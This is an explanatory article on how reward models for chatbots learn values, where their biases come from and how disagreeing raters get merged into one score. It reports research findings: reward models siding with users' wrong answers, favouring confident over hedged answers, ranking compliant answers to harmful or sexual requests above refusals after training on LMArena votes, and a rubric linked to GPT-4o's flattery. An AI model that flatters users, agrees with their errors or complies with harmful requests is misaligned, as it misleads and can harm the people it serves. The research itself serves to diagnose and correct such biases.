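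On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing. A model that simply gave high scores to certain words, perhaps because they are common, would have favoured them on both kinds of question. The differences were medium-sized by the usual convention (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

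The Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models, and still have more communion words than agency words among their top tokens. Across the vocabulary that the two families share, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included on average five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

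Christian and colleagues also tried a second dictionary covering five moral themes. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family ranked the words higher on "best" questions also did so on "worst" questions, which could mean that it scores those words higher whatever the question.

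These ten ready-made reward models differ in more than their starting model, which weakens the comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The ten also come from several developers who used different data and training methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same split in the language models themselves, ranking 82 nouns by how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each as the answer. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma communion, and the pattern again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. The pretrained result is the cleaner evidence, because companies often use their own preference data when they tune a model to follow instructions.

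### Treating one language model as a trained version of another

The formula behind direct preference optimisation, which recovers a score from a model's probabilities before and after training, gives another way to compare the two families. Nothing in the algebra requires that anyone actually trained one model from the other. One can take Gemma as the original and Llama as the policy, and ask what reward would have turned the first into the second:

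```
r(x, y) = β · ln( πLlama(y|x) / πGemma(y|x) ) + c(x)
```

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers. An answer has a high *implicit reward* if Llama is much more likely to give it than Gemma is.

The plain formula works badly in practice because of answers that neither model would ever give. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time and Gemma 3% of the time. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm is 2.3. Now take a scrap of code to which Llama gives one chance in a billion and Gemma one in ten trillion. That ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2, so the scrap of code would far outrank "Freedom". Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

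```
weighted score = (πLlama + πGemma)/2 · ln( πLlama / πGemma )
```

"Freedom" now scores 0.165 × 2.3, or 0.38, and the scrap of code scores almost zero. The weighted score measures which answers make the most visible difference between the two models. It is no longer strictly a reward, since training Gemma on it would not produce Llama. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. Those ten words had the highest weighted scores.

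They then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" scored highest. "Love" scored lower than every token except a pair of asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold text. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. This result covers only one question and two words, but it makes it unlikely that the split is a quirk of small models that better training will remove.

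### How much the comparisons change

To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in an earlier Skywork collection. Others learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons drawn from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 1,000 training steps, or 16,000 comparisons, and ran the exhaustive token search on each copy.

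In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first of these snapshots, narrowed over the first four, and then levelled off without closing. Both models moved towards the middle. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The comparisons clearly contained some information about these values, but training on them closed only part of the gap.

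The final gap depended much more on the number of comparisons than on their source. It took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure is rough because it rests on a single trained model for each starting point and amount of data, and it doesn't hold for every pair of starting models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. After 106,000 comparisons, they still differed from the Llama-based models as clearly as before, and during the Skywork run the gap, if anything, grew.

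The two reward models trained on the most data in the analysis came from Yang and colleagues, who trained them first on 632,000 comparisons and then on the Skywork collection. The pair still showed a striking gap. But the training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may well preserve the model's leanings too. The pair therefore shows that a large dataset doesn't guarantee the gap will close, but it is weak evidence that 632,000 comparisons would be too few under ordinary training.

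The gap probably stops shrinking partly because ordinary comparisons seldom set success against friendship. Most pairs differ in accuracy, clarity or detail, and once the model predicts those well, further training changes it very little. If so, a smaller number of comparisons chosen to differ in these two values might narrow the gap more than another 100,000 ordinary ones, just as varied candidate sets helped Zhang and colleagues. The training runs did not test this.

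The finding that a reward model partly inherits its values is solid, but how far those values affect a chatbot's full-length answers is uncertain. The evidence on this consists almost entirely of one-word answers to a question that few users ask. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found similar patterns, an encouraging but preliminary result. Their training runs covered two dimensions of value and models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters. They did not train language models against the two kinds of reward model to see whether the resulting advice would differ, for example about taking a job far from one's family.

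### Which judgements improve with more data

A developer can make human comparisons more effective by collecting more of them, collecting better ones, or giving the model practice at judging beforehand. Askell and colleagues tried the last option in 2021, adding a stage they called *preference model pretraining* between next-word training and training on human preferences. This stage used public data that already contained judgments: votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had quickly reverted. With large models, it improved accuracy after fine-tuning on only 500 or 5,000 pairs. The tests covered choices between summaries, likely endings to everyday descriptions, and ethics questions.

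Wang and colleagues took the idea much further with 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labelled by which had more net votes. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the kind of judgment:

- On spotting flaws, such as a planted factual error or a polished answer that misses the point, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
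- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics, code and science, size was decisive. The smallest model failed to improve on any of the six tests, the middle one improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six.
- On subjective preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size, and in some cases the error grew. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the one with 7 billion.

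The third result may be partly due to the tests. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while the voters and the AI judge behind two of the three subjective tests still rewarded both. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the largest model outperformed the middle one on the human judgments, but more forum data still did not help.

Forum votes were useful preparation for fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on three preference datasets, first without and then with the forum stage. All figures are adjusted for style.

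| Pairs used for fine-tuning | Votes on chatbot replies | Correct mathematics | Flawed but polished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 83.1% → 89.8% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 87.3% → 88.1% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

The forum stage helped most with mathematics, and its benefit shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. With 800,000 pairs, it added less than one percentage point on people's votes and nothing on flawed answers.

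A model can practice judging answers without any human judgments. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called POLAR to tell language models apart. Each example contained two answers from one language model and a third from another, and POLAR learned to give a higher score to the pair from the same model. The answers came from well over a hundred models and intermediate versions, so the researchers could generate as many examples as their budget allowed. POLAR's error on this task fell predictably with its size, by about 3% for each doubling of its parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked.

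This allows a rough measurement of what a model can do before it sees any human preference. In the test, POLAR received the top-ranked answer as a reference and had to pick the second-ranked answer over the third. The 1.8-billion-parameter version did so 66.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 74.0% afterwards. But the first figure depends heavily on the reference, since a simple measure of each candidate's textual similarity to it picked correctly 65.5% of the time. Ordinary reward models work without a reference, so POLAR's lead over them is also hard to interpret.

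Dou and colleagues found that the predictable gains on the pretraining task did not carry over neatly to people's preferences, on which the 7-billion-parameter version did about as well as the smaller one. Pretraining was more useful when they used the reward model's scores to train a policy. Policies trained with the small POLAR averaged 62.6 over 20 benchmarks, compared with 59.5 when POLAR was not pretrained.

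The Skywork models are the best evidence that accuracy on subjective preferences can rise substantially. The earlier model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on about 80,000 pairs, correctly predicted 62.2% of votes on chatbot replies. The 2025 model, built on the same Llama but trained on 26 million pairs, reached 77.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that taste does not improve with scale. The Skywork and Stack Exchange findings are compatible if improvement depends on whose taste the data records. Stack Exchange votes reflect what programmers and mathematicians find useful, so even 15 million of them may be of little help in predicting what people like in a chatbot. The Skywork pairs came mostly from collections made for training assistants.

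Quantity alone does not explain the improvement either. In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs left the reward model no better than the one they had started with. With a filtered set of about 290,000, it beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. They also tested what makes human labels useful. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what the user probably wanted and guidelines for the case, the score rose to 72.1. With search engines and other tools for checking facts and code, it reached 74.2. These scores average many tests that have a right answer, so they are better evidence for the value of checking than for how to learn taste.

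The starting model made a difference even at this scale. Liu and colleagues trained a second model on the same 26 million pairs, starting from Qwen3 8B instead of Llama 3.1 8B. It correctly predicted 70.6% of the votes on chatbot replies, almost seven percentage points below the Llama version.

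## Which features of an answer the score responds to

A single comparison cannot show whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its polish. From many comparisons, a reward model might learn a broad sense of what makes an answer good, with some biases. Or it might learn surface features that usually accompany good answers, such as bullet points and a confident tone.

A model that has learned a broad measure of quality and one that has learned only surface features, such as length, would both do well on ordinary test pairs, since good answers tend to have those features. They would differ on pairs where the better answer looks worse, such as a correct but rambling solution next to a crisp wrong one. The first model should still pick the correct solution most of the time, and removing its sensitivity to length should reduce its accuracy only slightly. The second should do little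 better than chance once surface features stop helping, and the features it rewards should vary a lot with who made the comparisons and which answers they saw.

### Finding features nobody named in advance

Researchers used to pick a feature, such as length or politeness, and test whether raters liked it. This can't turn up a preference that nobody had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features first. It works directly on the comparisons, without a reward model:

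1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting B's numbers from A's describes how the two answers differ.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to compress that difference into 32 numbers and rebuild the original from them. For a typical pair, only about four of the 32 may differ from zero. The network can therefore do well only if each number stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer having emojis and the other not.
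3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which one of the 32 numbers is large and describes the difference in a phrase. A smaller model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the number.
4. A regression estimates how well each feature predicts the rater's choice, after allowing for the difference in length.

In symbols, with e(A) for the numbers that describe answer A:

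```
e(A) - e(B) ≈ z1·v1 + z2·v2 + ... + z32·v32

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a + b·z + c·(length of A - length of B)))
```

Each v is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers, and each z measures how strongly a pair shows that pattern. The second line has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. Movva and colleagues fit it to one feature at a time, and b is the weight raters gave that feature.

The z values can be negative, which is unusual for this kind of network. In a 2025 preprint, Movva and colleagues explain that if the values could only be positive, a zero could mean either that neither answer has emojis or that B has more of them. With signed values, a positive number means A has more emojis, a negative number means B has more, and zero means there is no difference.

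The first three steps don't use the raters' choices, so they show what a dataset can measure. People in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction about starting conversations on values, but PRISM's pairs mostly differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations. This fits how Zhang and colleagues produced its answers, by asking one model for responses that reflect varied values.

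### How much a few features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and report most fully on five. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that the prediction for answer A is higher in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Over the five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, while reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing, calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

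Results varied widely around that average. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's gain on LMArena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The LMArena figure is striking because the regression uses features of the answers alone, and it is hard to tell whether an answer is right without the prompt. Answers do often reveal their prompts, as when one opens with "For a trip to Rome under $1000". Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so the figure covers only the more subjective conversations.

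The names of the features are approximate. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the naming check, and the average correlation between a name and its feature was 0.33. A feature can also predict choices without causing them. Written explanations from some Community Alignment annotators give the features some independent support. At least one of the pair's four active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

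### Clear and helpful, according to whom

Across the datasets, raters consistently preferred answers that addressed the request directly, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Movva and colleagues express each effect as the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, rather than less. An effect of −30 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time and its rival 65%. In Community Alignment, the effect was +36 points for being direct and practical, and −48 for using paragraphs instead of bullet points.

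Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The table gives some of the larger or more informative effects, in percentage points, for responses of equal length. The Reddit data are comments written by people, and the "chosen" comment in each pair has at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

| Dataset | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7 | Going along with violent or illegal requests, −14; uncertainty or deflection, −14 |
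| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone, +9 | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic, −14; asserting definite opinions, −8 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refusing the request, −31; leaving out sexual content, −14 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete steps instead of advice about mindset, +17 | Emphasis on sustainability, −34 |
| Reddit | Encouragement and anecdotes instead of guidance, +10; slang and informality, +7 | |

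Some features help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Movva and colleagues had one judge model label the same features in all five datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. Developers routinely merge such datasets, as with the Skywork collection, and training a model on a mixture may both reward and penalize the same feature.

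The result on sustainability shows how hard it is to tell what a rater objected to. The prompt for varied values had produced answers that brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it, and the pairs suggest that raters objected to this. Someone asked for help building a first website, and one answer began with the environmental impact of having an online presence. Someone else wanted a stylish outfit for a formal event and got advice to rent or buy second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

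A reward model could learn from these pairs that irrelevant material makes an answer worse or that the subject of sustainability does, and both lessons fit the data equally well. They would give opposite results for a person who asks how to cut a household's emissions, but the comparisons contain too few such prompts to show which lesson the model learned. Relevance probably doesn't fully explain the effect either, because its size varied with annotators' politics and country.

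Annotators' preferences differ most on formatting. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment annotator a personal weight for each feature, drawn from a bell curve around the group's average. For prose instead of lists, the average weight was −0.37 and the standard deviation between people was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. For direct, practical suggestions, the average was 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.22, so by the same reasoning only about 4% prefer fewer of them. Fitting only the prose weight to each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, improved the AUC on their other conversations by about 1.1%. A developer can get this small gain without also tailoring political content to each user.

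### Safety depends on who was choosing

What models learn about safety varies more from one set of comparisons to another than what they learn about clarity. Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. LMArena voters penalised refusal more heavily than any other feature. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had usually declined a harmful or sexual request while the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. Even in pairs without an explicit refusal, voters disliked answers that lacked sexual content.

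LMArena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, so someone who has just asked for an obscene story is unlikely to reward a model for declining to write it. The votes may record quite accurately what those users wanted, but they are a poor guide to what a developer would want a model to do.

A reward model trained on the votes learned to favour unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where a model has to give the best of four answers the highest score. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear change on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics and instruction following.

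The two LMArena releases the researchers used contained about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small share of the labels had a large effect. But the corrected model still failed on more than half of the safety questions. The gain is in how the reward model ranks ready-made answers, and it doesn't show how a policy trained against that model would behave. For the new labels, the researchers replaced the voters' preferences with their own judgment that refusing was right in these cases.

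*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined which features affected the scores given by two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version had trained on comparisons about summaries, answers from web searches and instruction following, and the later one had also trained on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to or took from the score.

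Other things being equal, the earlier version scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. The later version scored it 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2, and the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These results strongly suggest that comparisons can teach a reward model more than polish. But not every set of comparisons teaches it to favor harmless answers, since the earlier version was trained on comparisons too.

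In 26% of the pairs, the later reward model still scored the rejected answer higher, partly because the human labels are noisy. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its choice matched the human rater's 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model had also matched it, but only 34% of the time when neither had. The raters may have made mistakes in those last pairs, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may judge harmlessness similarly to each other and differently from the raters.

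Tone had a modest effect. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the tone of the answer raters chose less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI started from the reward model and worked back to a description in words. Their method, ARGO, searches for a rubric that makes a language-model judge choose as the reward model does. It looks for the rubric that minimises the average, over many pairs of answers, of

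```
KL( P_reward model(A over B), P_judge with rubric(A over B) )
```

KL divergence, used earlier to measure how far a policy had drifted, here measures the gap between the reward model's and the judge's predictions about the same pair of answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of winning. If the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.09. If the judge gives it only 20%, the divergence is 0.83. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce both which answer the reward model favours and how strongly.

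One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second, fixed model uses each rubric to judge a set of pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to write rubrics like those whose judgments best match the human preferences. The instructions for each new round also include the results of earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to the reward models trained on general users' and policy experts' choices. The general users' rubric ranked relevance first, concrete deliverables second ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies") and accuracy fourth. Its list of biases included accepting the user's premise, rewarding a confident tone and penalising caution. The experts' rubric rewarded giving exactly what was requested with few extras, ranked factual accuracy second, and penalised invented details and claims to have done things the model could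 not do. It also favoured refusals of under 60 words.

The two groups saw different prompts and different answers, so the comparison does not establish that ordinary users like confident answers and experts like accurate ones. If the experts' pairs contained more invented citations, their rubric would penalise invention more heavily even if both groups disliked it equally. Having both groups judge the same pairs would show whether their preferences differ. The general users' rubric is still a useful warning on its own, and Sodhi and colleagues connect it with GPT-4o's flattering behaviour.

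Rubrics also describe a reward model only partly. On the general users' data, rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices were about 76% accurate, so they got about a quarter of the choices wrong. Rubrics fitted to the users' own choices were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in human choices, which gives the search more consistent choices to fit. This is plausible, but it does not make the reward model a better judge than the users. Elsewhere in the post, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, and that measure favors rubrics fitted to the reward model's own choices. The judge is a capable language model that presumably also favors some answers regardless of the rubric, so some of the agreement may have little to do with the rubric.

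For reward models trained on judgments of how web pages look, the rubrics rank content, layout and typography above usability. In one example, the reward model favoured the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons did not work. Raters had compared the pages by appearance, so the model had learned to score appearance, and its score is not a sound measure of a page's overall quality.

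### Pairs that set substance against appearance

Rubrics and regressions describe which features accompany a high score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead changed one property of an answer at a time and measured the effect on the score. They tested five open reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, apparently the one Revel and colleagues studied.

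To test the effect of length, the researchers used grade-school mathematics problems. A language model solved each problem many times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, about 171 and 184 words on average. They then had the model pad the correct solution to about 477 words. To test the effect of confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. To test for sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

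| Reward model | Picks correct solution, concise | Picks correct solution, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
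| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

The DeBERTa model behaves here as if it scored only surface features. It doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and it seems to do well when the correct solution is padded only because that solution is longer. The four newer models do distinguish them, but they penalise padding so heavily that they more often score a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the earlier preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, though, the newer models' scores still tended to rise with length (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), so they do not penalise length in general.

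The penalty for hedging averaged 22.6 points. All five reward models usually preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, though it would make sense to penalize hedging only when the answer is correct. The bias against hedging fits the dislike of uncertainty that Movva and colleagues found in Anthropic's comparisons, although nobody has traced the bias in these models to their data.

The order of the options also affected results. When the prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, the DeBERTa model did better if the correct one came last, by 37 points on the mathematics problems. The newer models mostly did better if it came first. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the gap was 24 points on mathematics and at most about 3 points on the other three tests.

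Fein and colleagues also checked whether scores rise for text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. They measured how much more probability each of ten language models assigned to an answer than the other nine did, and correlated this with the score. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but for each reward model, they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provide, because if one of the ten models writes better answers, a perfect reward model would also give higher scores to text that resembles its writing.

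### Removing a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the biases without retraining. In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers h in the model's internal state. They averaged h over padded solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed whatever part of h lies along p:

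```
h' = h - (p·h) p
corrected score = w·h' = score - (p·h)(w·p)
```

The term p·h measures how verbose the answer is, and w·p measures how much the score depends on verbosity. The correction works well if the model represents verbosity along a single direction and that direction represents little else.

This is accurate enough for length and hedging. With the correction, the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the average penalty for hedging fell to about zero. Correcting for the order of options helped some models and had no effect on others.

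The method failed for sycophancy because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On one varied set of reasoning tests, it cut the rate at which the larger Qwen-based model favored a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the reward model had got wrong by itself, it also cut the rate at which the model favored a *correct* suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction for agreeing with the user evidently carries useful information, since users are often right. Fein and colleagues did not expect a single direction to work for writing style either, because style is so closely tied to content.

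### A sense of quality or a bundle of correlates

The newer reward models respond to more than an answer's appearance. Given a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, both written by the same language model, they picked the correct one 75% to 85% of the time. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, order and hedging together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It should have fallen much further if it depended mostly on those three features.

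In the hedging experiment, before the correction, the Skywork model built on Llama favoured the plain version of a correct answer almost every time on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, whether or not it had ranked that answer first. After the correction, it favoured the plain version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first and 33.7% of the time when it had not. The model seems to have contained information about how likely an answer was to be right, which its bias towards confident wording had hidden.

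The score responds to separate features of an answer rather than to one broad sense of quality. In 24% to 58% of cases, a single sentence from the user made the newer models stop favoring an answer they had ranked correctly. Raters in different datasets rewarded opposite things, and training on LMArena's votes reversed a model's ranking of safe answers. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues built six tests for separate dimensions of preference and found that reward models have difficulty capturing several of them at once, which should be easier for a model with a general grasp of good answers.

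The evidence on each side also comes largely from different kinds of prompt. Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer, and found that a few simple features explain much of the preference between answers. Fein and colleagues worked mostly with questions that have a correct answer, and found that the newer models track correctness. Both could be right, since a reward model may use knowledge of the subject when a question has a correct answer and fall back on format and tone when it doesn't. Testing this would require applying both methods to the same reward model across both kinds of prompt.

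It is also unclear which features count as superficial. One Community Alignment annotator chose a cycling itinerary because its list format made the route easier to read and understand. A regression that finds a preference for lists can't separate this reason from a habit of rewarding lists whatever they contain. Changing the format while keeping the content fixed would show whether format matters, but not whether it should matter to a reader planning a route.

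Even a correction that passes every test may not have removed the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) proves that, on any fixed set of test answers, a correction that worked can look identical to one that went too far or one that shifted training toward a related bias, even to someone who knows each answer's true quality. The difference appears only when a policy is trained on the corrected score and begins to write answers unlike those in the test set. In one experiment, a length penalty made the policy's answers shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

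## What a single score does when raters disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score even when raters disagree, as Community Alignment's annotators do over whether they prefer lists or prose. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all raters value answers alike, and treats the minority's choices as noise. If raters actually have different preferences, training merges them into a single ranking, much as an election does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, even if no developer chose it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, can therefore help predict which answers a single score will favour.

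### The voting rule inside the formula

Suppose 55% of raters rank answer a over b over c, and the other 45% rank b over c over a. The table shows the share of comparisons each answer wins.

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| c | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, b gets the highest score, although a majority prefers a to b. Without c, a comes first by 55 to 45, even though no rater ranked c first or changed their mind about a and b.

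The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, ranks candidates by their average win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a score fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss puts answers in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise there may be no best solution.

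Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted average win rate for each answer y matches the real one:

```
average over z of 1 / (1 + e^-(r(y) - r(z)))  =  average over z of P(y chosen over z)
```

Here z runs over all the answers, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

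In the example, the fitted scores put b 0.53 above a, and a 0.99 above c. The model predicts that 63% of raters will pick b over a, but only 45% do. No three scores can match the raters' choices on all three pairs, and the fitted scores give the lowest total loss. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, the best policy multiplies the odds of b against a by about 200.

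Real datasets seldom contain every pair equally often, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted score depends on which comparisons are in the data. In the example, if the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, b comes first only when c makes up more than a tenth of the draws. Two developers with the same raters and the same three answers could therefore get different winners just because one developer's language model writes c more often.

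Near-duplicates have the same effect, since a few paraphrases of c raise its share of the candidates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each answer in the loss by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases then have to split a weight between them, though whoever uses the method has to decide how to measure closeness.

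The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If a's supporters, the 55% majority, pretend to prefer c to b, b's average falls to 45% and a wins. A contractor paid to label data has little reason to do this, but someone voting on a public website might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a partial defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which takes the median of several separately fitted estimates.

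b isn't obviously the wrong winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank a last. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. Broad acceptability may well be a sensible aim for a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer. It is harder to defend letting the frequency of c, which nobody ranks first, decide between a and b.

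### Strength of feeling

Suppose 60% of people find answer A better than answer B by 0.1 on some scale of benefit, while A badly hurts the other 40%, who would be one point better off with B. On average, people are 0.34 worse off with A. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the data contain only A's 60% win rate, and A's fitted score is 0.41 higher than B's.

If the strengths were the other way round, with 60% gaining a full point from A and 40% losing 0.1, A would be better by 0.56 on average, but the recorded choices would be identical. No training method can use this pair alone to tell the two populations apart, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even comparisons of every possible pair are not always enough. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for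 low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

They also identify a case in which pooling works. If people's departures from the average view are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted score ranks answers by average benefit. The ranking can go wrong when some answers are much more divisive than others. Counting strength of feeling in full would not always be better, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

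Raters' mistakes supply some of the missing information. Suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a sharpness s. At s = 5, people who slightly prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while those harmed by A almost never do. A then wins just 38% of comparisons, and B correctly gets the higher score. At s = 50, people rarely make mistakes, and A again wins almost 60% of comparisons.

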